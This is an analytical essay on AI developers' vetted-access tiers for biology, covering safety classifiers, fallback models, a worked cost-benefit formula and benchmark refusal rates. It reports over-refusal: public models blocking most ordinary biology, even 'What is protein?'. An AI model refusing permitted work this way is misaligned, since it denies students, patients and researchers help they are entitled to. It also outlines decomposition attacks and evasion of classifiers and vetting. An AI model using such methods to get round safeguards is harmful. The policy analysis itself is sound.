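# Do vetted-access programs justify stricter public limits on biology in AI models?

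## How AI developers came to offer two levels of access in biology

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a good part of the desk work of biology, including summarising papers, planning experiments, analysing genetic sequences and designing proteins. Some of that help would also be useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both responded by offering two levels of access to help with biology. Anyone who signs up gets a restricted version, and researchers whom the company has checked can get one with fewer restrictions.

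A model's *public default* is what it will and will not do in biology for users the developer has not vetted. A *vetted tier*, which the companies mostly call trusted access, gives checked organizations or people a model with fewer biology restrictions. The dispute is about whether running a vetted tier justifies restricting everyone else more tightly.

### Why the text of a request is not enough

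A request is *dual-use* if its answer could serve beneficial research or serious harm, depending on who asks and why. Many requests in biology are dual-use. The simplest example in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about a model the company had released to the public two months earlier, is the live vaccine, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on snake venom in which scientists isolated the components that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either task reads much the same whether the sender intends to help people or harm them.

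In *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, Leong (2026) reports the view of Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, that attackers rarely ask a model outright for a bioweapon and instead ask for small pieces of specialised help, each of which could belong to an ordinary project.

The developers want to withhold *uplift*, the help a model gives towards a harmful task beyond what the person could get without it. A fact that any search engine returns gives no uplift, even if it sounds alarming, but advice on why an experiment keeps failing might give a lot.

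Developers rely heavily on *safety classifiers* to enforce the public default. These are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as being in a restricted category. Anthropic writes rules for what the category includes and excludes, creates training examples from them, and trains the classifier on those examples. When the classifier blocks something, the developer can refuse the user or use a *fallback*, passing the request to a less capable model. The user then still gets an answer, though a weaker one on hard subjects.

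Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. Blocking a harmless request is called a *false positive* or over-refusal, and some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets the boundary to also catch requests that are very probably harmless but close to the restricted ones, and calls this area the *safety margin*. Better training can narrow this margin.

However, better training does not help the vaccine researcher who asks how to grow a virus. Her request is dual-use and Anthropic wants the classifier to block it, so the company counts the block as correct even though she is honest and her project may save lives. She can get an answer from the stronger model only if Anthropic changes the rule for everyone or finds out who she is.

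### From exemptions to verification programs

Developers paired filters with exemptions from early on. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) describes classifiers that screened conversations in real time for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company was mainly concerned about people with basic scientific training, who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make progress. Some customers could use the models without these classifiers if their business required it. Anthropic vetted them by hand for legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. It considered abuse of the exemptions by attackers possible but unlikely, but it still paid outside firms to watch for stolen access keys, especially those of exempt organizations.

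OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the system as "High" in biology under its own risk framework, which triggered stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an exception for select institutions that already had service agreements with the company. They could get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still blocked anything related to weaponization. OpenAI conceded that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

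In April 2026 OpenAI went further and launched a separate model for biologists, GPT-Rosalind. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, the first customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the equipment company Thermo Fisher Scientific. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that only qualified enterprise customers in the United States could use it initially. A month later OpenAI announced an offshoot for defence against biological threats. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it promised to sponsor access for developers it trusted to build protective tools.

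In June 2026, Anthropic instead released one model under two names. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, but classifiers sent most requests about biology and chemistry to an existing model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the filters lifted, was available only to a small group of customers, who at that point worked in computer security. Anthropic had planned a biology program but had not yet started it.

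This block was much broader than the 2025 one, and Anthropic gave two reasons for it. It had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific problems. In one of its tests, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. The data were unpublished, and the new models beat specialised protein models without specific training for the task. Anthropic saw the result as promising for gene therapy but also as a warning, because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test covers one of the simplest viral traits and comes from the company itself, so it is better evidence that models are gaining the ability to design viruses than that they already have it.

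pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned of the rerouting. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and, by its own count, cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now expect Fable 5 itself to answer far more questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later that month Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions for scientists.

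The promised tier arrived in September 2026 with the next version of the model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduces the Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, which had just enrolled its first participants. They got Claude Mythos 5.1 with a set of biology safeguards meant for professional research. This was slightly more cautious than the June plan to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards altogether. For the time being, Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of US organizations.

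On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same pattern. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply through the verification program. By Anthropic's measurements, the filters for the public have loosened again, but Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and hands them to Opus 5.

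The order of these events complicates both sides' accounts. Anthropic blocked almost all biology in June, about three months before it announced the first participants in its verification program. It said that using a crude, broad filter let it release the model weeks or months earlier than a careful one would have. Fallback made the strict default tolerable that summer, to the extent that anything did, since hardly any biologist could have used the vetted tier. The tier has not stopped Anthropic from relaxing the default since then, but the August change favoured patients, clinicians and students with textbook questions. Anthropic now offers people whose research questions it blocks a way to apply for vetted access.

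### The two positions

Defenders of the pairing start from cases like the vaccine researcher's. If nothing in her message distinguishes her from an attacker, a developer with a single setting for all users must help both or refuse both. Checking identity and affiliation provides the missing information. Once scientists with a real need have vetted access, the developer can refuse anonymous dual-use requests with less harm to science, and defenders argue that it should, because one successful attack could be catastrophic. Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life-sciences products, told reporters that the aim is to get the most use out of the model while limiting misuse, according to Axios. Anthropic argues that the public benefits too. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company credits Fable's strong safeguards with making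 it possible to offer the model to all users. On this view, people without credentials give up some help with biology but get a frontier model for everything else without having to wait.

Critics of vetted access point to the people it leaves out. A student, a retired virologist or a self-taught programmer who analyses genomes at home may have the same question as a Moderna employee but no institution to vouch for them. The critics worry that a vetted tier makes a blanket restriction on such people look acceptable, because "researchers can apply". It may also reduce the pressure on the developer to make its filters more precise, since the most influential customers no longer run into them. The critics also object in principle that users must prove they are legitimate, when arguably the developer should have to justify the restriction. When csernab complained about OpenAI's coding tool on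 the company's forum, in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, the replies pointed to the form for trusted access. One thread doesn't show how many people are in that position, but it illustrates the habit the critics dislike of answering a complaint about the filter with an invitation to apply for an exemption.

### What the dispute turns on

Defenders and critics can agree that AI models should refuse some requests and make exceptions for some scientists. Their disagreement covers five narrower questions, and a person could side with the defenders on some and the critics on others.

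A strict default can hinder legitimate research, and how much a vetted tier reduces that harm depends on its *coverage*, the share of legitimate dual-use demand that it serves. Coverage measured by value can differ greatly from coverage measured by number of people. A tier that admits a few dozen drug companies and large institutes might capture much of the medical value at stake and still leave out most of the people who ask. The harm also depends on how much worse the fallback is for people outside the tier. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 with its filters on and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where the filters intervened. That 0.7-point gap is an average over a general science test, so it can hide a large loss in the few disputed fields that the filters cover.

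The precision of the filters matters just as much. If a classifier blocked only dangerous material, the public would have little to complain about and there would be little need for vetted access. The August update counts against the defenders' position, because the filter lost most of its blocks in two months and the company still considered it safe, which suggests that much of the earlier blocking was unnecessary. The update also counts against the claim that developers have no incentive to improve their filters.

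The benefit of stricter public limits is the risk they remove. A would-be attacker whom Fable refuses can still try the fallback model, the scientific literature, or an *open-weight model*, one that anyone can download and run outside its developer's control. The attacker can also try to get into the vetted tier. The share of malicious demand that gets in is the tier's *leakage*. It deserves more attention now that Anthropic names well-resourced groups among its concerns, since such a group can more easily pass as a respectable laboratory than a lone novice can. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could base an estimate of the risk on solid real-world statistics.

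Deciding whom to vet raises practical questions of staff and paperwork as well as questions of fairness. So far, the programs have worked mainly through organizations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, for example, directs eligible business customers to apply and warns that a subscription does not include access. This matters to anyone who defends strict public limits by pointing to vetted access, because that defense applies only to people who can get such access.

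The last disagreement is about who should have to prove what, and better data alone will not settle it. At present, applicants must prove most of the case by satisfying the company about their institution, the purpose of their work and the security around it. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, an approved customer must also generally cover third-party claims against OpenAI if someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the rules. Critics ask whether the developer should, in return, have to show that a category it blocks would give real uplift, and lift the block when that stops being true.

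## Why a vetted tier can make a stricter default cheaper

The defenders' argument depends on how little a developer can learn about a user from a message. A classifier can read the whole conversation, including the model's answers, but the user supplied the request and the story around it, and an attacker can tell the same story a vaccine researcher would. An employer's confirmation or a biosafety certificate is harder to fake than a paragraph about a thesis project, so a developer that checks such documents gains information that no classifier could extract from the text.

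With that information, the developer can set separate rules for the public and for vetted users, and so be stricter with the public while hindering science less. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes this approach. The public would get high-level explanations of subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, but not the step-by-step instructions or laboratory troubleshooting that could enable a novice to complete the work. Vetted institutions would get "maximally helpful models".

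Supporters of vetted access also argue that the tier itself improves safety. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* recommends giving responsible defenders advanced capabilities as part of the best way to strengthen biological security. If that is right, a developer that refuses everyone also slows down the people who build vaccines and detection systems. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which covers specialised tools such as those that predict how readily a new virus spreads, adds that managed access provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool after they get it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle biology tasks at different levels of risk, rejects a single standard for an open consumer assistant and a platform that serves verified life scientists.

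### Wybitul's access-control framework

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), a workshop paper from ETH Zurich, develops the argument in detail. It opens with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine designer and someone who wants a virus that escapes immunity need the answer.

Vaccine designers need answers to ordinary questions about surface proteins and antibodies, but a model that answers them is open to what computer scientists call a decomposition attack. Any current model should refuse to explain how to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it, so the attacker splits that request into a series of these ordinary questions and gets an answer to each. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence described attackers using much the same tactic.

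Wybitul finds that none of the existing defences solves this. *Unlearning*, which tries to delete knowledge from a trained model, also takes it away from the vaccine designer. Safety training and classifiers can respond to context, but the user supplies that context and can make it up. Better resistance to *jailbreaks*, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards, would not help either, because a decomposition attack can consist entirely of questions the model is supposed to answer.

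In Wybitul's alternative, the developer and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and attach a check to each. In the paper's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for CRISPR gene editing require proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification. The categories are meant to be narrow. For example, growing a dangerous pathogen involves obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and running specialised equipment, and experts would rate each step by how often people use that knowledge for harmless and harmful purposes. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent because its schedules list the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

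When an answer falls into a category the user has not unlocked, the system refuses and shows the user which check would unlock it. If the classifier's result is uncertain, the system can let the model write its answer but log the exchange and review it before the user sees the answer. Wybitul estimates that a one-time identity check costs under two dollars per user. The check would mostly deter people and leave a trail for investigators. Only the certifications would test whether someone can handle dangerous material responsibly.

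Wybitul calls this a high-level proposal and acknowledges that nobody has validated any of its three methods of sorting answers into risk categories for that purpose. A developer could train a separate model for each level of access, which would be hard to attack but might mean maintaining dozens of models. It could also confine the restricted knowledge to special modules inside one model, but this method is still only theoretical. The third method uses classifiers outside the model, which already exist but are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, a gap that attackers can exploit. Anthropic's release of one model under two names comes closest to this third method.

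Wybitul concedes other problems too. Some dangerous knowledge may not split into harmless and harmful parts, and classifiers will block harmless requests. Researchers in countries without a suitable certificate could be shut out, and a system that ties real names to scientific questions creates a risk of surveillance.

### Relieving researchers and tightening the default

Wybitul distinguishes two uses of access controls, only one of which bears on stricter public limits. In the other, a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused. Honest users lose nothing, because they can either apply or accept the refusal as before. Wybitul considers this a clear improvement as long as the checks deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. This is a good argument for a vetted tier, but it doesn't justify a stricter default, because it assumes the refusals are already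 in place.

A developer can also require verification for something that was previously open to everyone. Even a perfect system then burdens honest users, who have to get verified. Wybitul accepts that in many fields the best policy may be to leave things as they are, but makes an exception for pathogen biology.

The exception rests on an estimate of how many users would notice. Wybitul considers a badly tuned system that demands verification for every question about pathogens, and estimates how common such questions are from the Anthropic Economic Index, a set of a million anonymised conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, grouped by topic. Wybitul counted topics whose descriptions contained strings such as "virus", "genom", "immune" or "infect" and dropped those with strings such as "nutri" or "agric", which left 0.85% of the total. A similar search for biology of any kind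 gave 2.98%. Since one existing classifier system already refuses about 0.5% of queries by mistake, Wybitul thinks developers would probably accept the added friction.

This is the weakest part of the paper. The count may be too high, because the keywords include "neuro" and "cell", which pick up a lot of material unrelated to pathogens. It could also be too low, because the data leave out business customers, and most questions from drug companies would come from that group.

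The bigger problem is that the percentage is a share of all chatbot conversations. Almost any specialised subject makes up a tiny share of those, including subjects where a block would do great damage. The percentage shows how few people the block would affect, but not what they would lose. The launch of Fable 5 offers partial evidence of this. By Anthropic's early count, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, yet the rerouting still drew a swift backlash.

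### The trade-off as a formula

A better comparison weighs the value that honest users lose against the harm that the restriction prevents. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) proposed a general method for this, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. It multiplies two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much a restriction reduces the harm compared with how much it reduces the value. A higher product means a stronger case for restricting.

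One of Anderljung and Hazell's examples is close to biology. Two researchers reversed the toxicity penalty in a drug-discovery program and within hours had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggested that developers of such programs filter out highly toxic compounds by default and set up an approval process for researchers who need them to develop countermeasures. In their terms, the approval process makes the restriction more targeted.

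A short formula can show how much difference a vetted tier makes. The formula and its numbers are an illustration and come from no developer or study. For one category of request, let:

- *N* be the number of legitimate requests;
- *b* be the value lost when the developer refuses one of them, after subtracting whatever the user still gets from a fallback model;
- *H* be the expected harm that the developer would avert by refusing everyone;
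- *c* be coverage, the share of the legitimate demand that the vetted tier serves;
- *a* be the cost of applying and waiting, per request;
- *l* be leakage, the share of the malicious demand that gets into the tier.

Without a tier, refusing everyone averts *H* and costs *Nb*, so it is worth doing if

H > Nb.

With a tier, people outside it still lose *b* on each request, which comes to (1 − c)Nb. People inside it get their answers but bear the cost of applying, which comes to cNa. Some attackers get in as well, so the strict default now averts only (1 − l)H. Refusing the public is worth doing if

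H > [(1 − c)Nb + cNa] / (1 − l).

Suppose there are 100,000 legitimate requests, and refusing one loses a unit of value. Applying for vetted access uses up a tenth of a unit per request, and a tenth of malicious requests get through the tier. Without a tier, the developer should refuse by default only if refusing everyone would prevent more than 100,000 units of harm. If a tier covers 60% of legitimate requests, that threshold falls to about 51,100. If it covers only 20%, the threshold is about 91,100, so the tier makes little difference.

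Now suppose that refusing everyone would avert 70,000 units of harm and destroy 100,000 units of value. The developer should not do this without a tier, and with one it should refuse the public only if coverage exceeds about 41%. Anderljung and Hazell's ratios lead to the same conclusion. The Value Ratio is 0.7, and restricting is justified when the product of this and the Targetedness Ratio exceeds 1. At 60% coverage, the restriction removes 90% of the harm and 46% of the value, so the Targetedness Ratio is about 1.96 and the product is about 1.37. At 20% coverage, the product is only about 0.77.

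The defenders are right that a vetted tier can make a stricter default worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. But this is true only for a certain range of harm, which runs from 51,100 to 100,000 at 60% coverage. If the harm is below that range, the developer should answer everyone. Above it, refusing the public would be justified even without a tier, and the tier only spares researchers from the refusals.

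### How leakage limits the argument

Leakage means a category must be more dangerous before refusing the public is justified. It also limits how dangerous a category can be before the developer should stop serving vetted users too. Compared with refusing everyone, a tier restores cN(b − a) in value and lets through lH in harm, so it is worth running only while cN(b − a) is larger than lH. With the same invented numbers, the two limits are as follows.

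| Coverage | Refusing the public beats answering everyone if H is above | Refusing vetted users too beats running the tier if H is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91,100 | 180,000 |
| 40% | 71,100 | 360,000 |
| 60% | 51,100 | 540,000 |
| 80% | 31,100 | 720,000 |

If coverage falls below about 11%, a tier that leaks this much is never the best policy. Either answering everyone or refusing everyone would be better, depending on the level of harm.

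The last column is a problem for defenders who base their case on catastrophe. Anthropic justified its very broad block at launch by saying that misuse of Fable in biology could be catastrophic. If *H* is a million units, a tier with 10% leakage lets through 100,000 units of harm and, even with perfect coverage, gives back only 90,000 units of value. The larger the harm, the stronger the case for refusing vetted scientists as well, unless the vetting is very good. At 1% leakage, the same tier would let through only 10,000 units of harm and would be well worth having.

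In practice, developers withhold some answers even from vetted users. OpenAI's special access program for institutions still blocks answers associated with weaponization. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark that sorts biology requests into three categories, proposes keeping restrictions on the most dangerous regulated pathogens and toxins even for verified researchers. Both positions make sense if harm in those categories exceeds the upper limit.

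*BioTIER* also names several ways that leakage could happen. Approved users may share their credentials, impostors may pose as someone else, and oversight varies from place to place. Most fundamentally, a developer can verify identity much more easily than intent, so a virologist at a real institute would pass every identity check even if she planned to cause harm.

Leakage should also be measured by share of expected harm, because counting attackers can mislead. The attackers most likely to get through vetting are those with money, training and an institution behind them, who are also the most able to use what they get. If one attacker in ten gets in but accounts for half of the expected harm, *l* is 0.5. At 60% coverage, the bar then rises from 51,100 to 92,000, which removes most of the tier's advantage.

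A developer can reduce leakage by vetting more strictly or by holding customers responsible for misuse. OpenAI's terms make customers cover third-party claims when someone misuses their credentials, which gives a company a strong reason to guard its logins. Anthropic by default keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Measures like these can also deter or delay honest applicants, so the strictest vetting process is not necessarily the best. If the burden of applying rose from 0.1 to 0.5 units per request in the example, the harm needed to justify refusing the public at 60% coverage would rise to about 77,800 units, and refusal would no longer be worthwhile at 70,000.

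### Why the case has to be made category by category

The effort of applying also explains why coverage differs so much between kinds of request. An application takes about the same effort however many questions the applicant has. A laboratory that uses a model every day can spread that effort over thousands of requests. Someone who wants to understand a blood test, or a student with a homework problem about cell division, will never apply, because the effort exceeds anything they could gain. Most of these people would not qualify anyway.

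In such categories *c* is close to zero, and the condition for refusing becomes H > Nb/(1 − l), which is no easier to meet than the condition without a tier. A developer that wants to block health questions or schoolwork therefore can't justify the block by pointing to a program for drug companies. It has to show that the block is worth everything the people asking would lose.

Anthropic's August 2026 update fits this reasoning. Anthropic wrote the benign uses into the rules its classifier learns from, rather than telling patients and students to apply for access. It promised trusted access only for the professional research it continued to block. A vetted tier is a plausible solution for professional researchers, but not for patients and students.

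A developer that evaluates two categories of request together may block one that it should leave open. Suppose it receives 50,000 requests about molecular design and 50,000 coursework questions, with all the other numbers as before. The tier covers 90% of the demand for molecular design, and refusing everyone there would avert 65,000 units of harm. It covers none of the demand for coursework help, where refusing everyone would avert 5,000. Taken together, coverage is 45% and the harm at stake is 70,000, which is above the bar of about 66,100, so the developer concludes that it should refuse the public in both categories. Taken separately, the block on molecular design gains 49,000 units on balance and the block on coursework loses 45,500, so the developer would do far better to block only molecular design.

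Defenders can reasonably reply that the categories are not independent. If an attacker can assemble a dangerous answer from harmless-looking pieces, answering coursework questions may reveal something that the block on molecular design was meant to withhold. The harm averted by blocking one category therefore depends on what the developer leaves open elsewhere. This is why decomposition attacks matter so much to Wybitul's case, and it may justify blocking some requests that look innocent on their own. But the developer still has to show that those particular pieces add something an attacker needs. Otherwise the same argument would justify blocking all of biology, including textbook material.

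When a program opens matters as much as which category it covers. A vetted tier helps nobody until it opens, so it could not have justified Anthropic's broad block on biology in the summer of 2026.

### Coverage by value and coverage by people

The formula gives every legitimate request the same value, but some are worth more than others. Suppose 100,000 people each have one request. Ten thousand of them work at large companies and institutes, and their requests are worth seven units each. The other 90,000 are students, independent scientists and people at small organizations, whose requests are worth a third of a unit each. The total is 100,000 units, the same as if every request were worth one unit. A tier that admits everyone in the first group and nobody in the second covers 10% of the people but 70% of the value.

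Measured by value, the case for refusing the public is strong with this tier. Outsiders lose 30,000 units and insiders lose 1,000 to the application process, so the bar falls to about 34,400. Using the 10% figure instead would give a bar of about 101,100 and make the tier look useless. Value is the right measure if the aim is to maximise total benefit, but it is much harder to observe than the number of people, and the developer usually estimates it. A developer that assumes large institutions do the valuable work will conclude that a tier for them covers most of the value.

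Even a correct total doesn't show who bears the burden. In this example, the 90,000 outsiders bear nearly all of it, while everyone shares in the lower risk of an attack, including the companies that kept their access. A defender can reply that many safety rules work this way and that the outsiders are also protected from a pandemic, which is fair if the harm averted is as large as the developer thinks. The tier saves 69,000 units compared with refusing everyone. Although the formula doesn't require it, the developer could make the tier fairer still by using some of that saving to help the outsiders, for example by paying for their applications or improving the fallback model.

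### The least certain number

A developer can measure most of the formula's inputs. It can count blocked requests, record how long applications take, and compare its best model's answers with the fallback's. Wybitul suggests trying a restriction on some users first to measure how much it hinders them. Leakage is harder to measure, but a developer could at least test its vetting with fake applications.

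The expected harm, by contrast, depends on rare attacks and on what the attackers would have achieved without the model. OpenAI says that its capability assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get to a biological weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict real-world misuse. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the chemical and biological risk assessment for Mythos 5.1, objects that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and disclosed no independent evaluation of those risks.

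That uncertainty matters a great deal because a vetted tier changes what the developer should do only within a narrow range of harm estimates. At 60% coverage, the top of that range is only about twice the bottom. If the true figure in the example were 45,000 instead of 70,000, the developer should answer everyone, and if it were 120,000, it should refuse the public with or without a tier. Raising coverage to 80% widens the range to between 31,100 and 100,000, so a developer that is unsure about the harm has more reason to admit more people to the tier.

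## How precisely public filters separate dangerous from harmless biology

In the formula, a developer's filter blocks only one category of request. Real filters also block requests outside that category. When a filter blocks a harmless homework question, the person asking loses an answer and nobody is safer. Vetted access does little for the people affected by these mistakes, since hardly any of them would apply for it. The case for strict public limits therefore depends a good deal on how common the mistakes are.

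### How a developer sets the boundary

A safety classifier's boundary starts with written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. These rules have to settle many awkward cases, such as whether a question about how a virus enters a cell counts as schoolwork or virology research.

The classifier learns from examples of allowed and restricted requests, not from the rules themselves, so it can misclassify a request even when the written rule is clear. It can also miss a whole subject if the people who wrote the rules and examples overlooked it.

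A typical classifier scores each request by roughly estimating how likely it is to belong to the restricted category. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks every request that scores above it. A lower threshold blocks more of the requests the developer worries about, but also more harmless ones. Developers can create a safety margin by deliberately setting the threshold low.

Evasion is one reason to give a filter a safety margin. If the filter stopped only openly dangerous requests, attackers could get past it by sounding harmless. A change that helps honest users may also make the filter easier to fool, so a developer has to test a new classifier against people trying to fool it as well as on ordinary traffic.

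### Moving the boundary and sharpening it

A developer can reduce false positives by raising the threshold at which the classifier blocks a request, but this also lets more restricted requests through. Writing clearer rules and better examples can reduce false positives without that tradeoff, because the classifier then confuses harmless and restricted requests less often.

Outsiders have trouble telling which of the two has happened, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a model receives 10,000 biology requests, and the developer's rules put 200 of them in the restricted category.

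| Filter | Restricted requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Total blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, low threshold | 4 | 2,450 | 2,646 |
| Original classifier, higher threshold | 30 | 490 | 660 |
| Retrained classifier | 4 | 490 | 686 |

Raising the threshold and retraining both cut the number of blocks by about three quarters, but the higher threshold lets 30 restricted requests through, while the retrained classifier lets through only four. If a company announces a percentage drop in blocks, the public can't tell which kind of change it made unless the company also publishes how many restricted requests the filter misses.

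Blocks can also fall because a developer changes its rules. If Anthropic decided to allow toxicology for everyone, its classifier would block fewer requests without getting any better at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones. Something similar happened in computer security in September 2026, when Anthropic said its newest safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives in that field. It attributed part of the drop to its decision to let people use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities.

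### Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology blocked. It said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is a share of sessions on every subject, and it combines the filters for computer security, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. Wybitul searched Claude conversations and estimated that about 3% involved biology of any kind. If Fable's users asked about biology at a similar rate, the safeguards could have blocked every biology question and still triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

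*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected results from outside testers. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every block as a failure. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that the model refused about 35% of them. Artificial Analysis, whose index covers many subjects, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks. Test questions aren't typical of what people ask, and the filters for chemistry and computer security account for some of these blocks. Still, the launch filter blocked a lot of ordinary science.

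The filter also responded differently to the same question at different times. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch, the system switched to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Either Anthropic had adjusted the filter in the meantime or the filter was inconsistent.

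The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Before retraining the classifier, the company asked internal and external experts to comment on the new rules. Anthropic says the classifier got better at distinguishing benign requests from dual-use ones, and its diagram also shows the boundary moving through the safety margin towards the dual-use region. If the diagram is accurate, the move itself let through only content that Anthropic considers very likely harmless. That depends on the classifier ranking requests in roughly the right order, which can't be checked from a count of blocks. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no rate.

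The 85% figure implies that at most 15% of the launch filter's blocks were on restricted requests, assuming the new classifier still blocks every restricted request that the launch filter blocked. The imprecision was partly deliberate, as the company had said at launch that its safeguards were stricter than ideal.

The same figure is of little use to a virologist, whose questions still went to Opus 5. Blocks on questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework could nearly disappear while blocks on her own work stayed unchanged. The average also doesn't show how much of the other 15% was harmless. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that users had complained about harmless requests setting off the filter, sometimes mid-task. It also quotes a joke that even after the update Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". These reports don't measure how often false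 positives occur, but Anthropic itself expects some to remain.

Fable 5.2 came out in November. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's early testing on its chat and coding products, the new model had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 blocked biology about as often as Fable 5 did after the August update, then for every 100 blocks at launch there would have been about 15 in August and nine in November. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from separate tests and the mix of users may have changed in between.

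Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. That matters more for safety than the 40%, since a filter that blocks less but is just as hard to get past has probably become better at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones. But "robust" usually refers to deliberate evasion, and a filter can resist that as well as before while missing more undisguised restricted requests. For comparison, Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 said that more than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on all kinds of requests, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. That result was in the announcement's discussion of cybersecurity, and Anthropic gave no comparable result there for biology.

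No outside organization appears to have checked the 85% or the 40%, or the claim that robustness hasn't changed. The drop in blocks is plausible because users would have noticed if it hadn't happened. But only Anthropic can currently see whether the filter still stops as much dangerous material. Part of the check would be easy, because Vals AI's method of counting each block as a failure would work just as well on Fable 5.2.

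### BioTIER's test of 52 models

The biosecurity researchers who wrote *BioTIER* compared a much wider range of models, and they summarise the results in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. They fall into three sets:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance**, 249 prompts on the most dangerous subjects, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens. Models should refuse these for practically everyone.
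- **Biomedical DURC** (short for dual-use research of concern), 149 prompts that models should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers. In one of them, a scientist wants help rewriting a project proposal that a biosafety council has flagged.
- **Related Biology**, 144 prompts that models should always answer. One asks how to distinguish antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection.

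Sixty of the harmless prompts are deliberately close to the boundary with dangerous ones, on subjects such as the history of bioweapons programs or how epidemiologists measure transmission. The other 84 cover ordinary biology.

The researchers gave each model each prompt ten times, with no tools and no follow-up questions. If the developer's filter activated, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models voted on whether the answer contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, but a response that gave only general background counted as a refusal.

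The table gives the first result for some of the models. Where the paper reports a range for a group of models, the table gives the range.

| Model | Refused, of the prompts it should refuse for the public | Answered, of the harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86.3–89.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95.3–97.8% |
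| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | about 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | about 98–100% |

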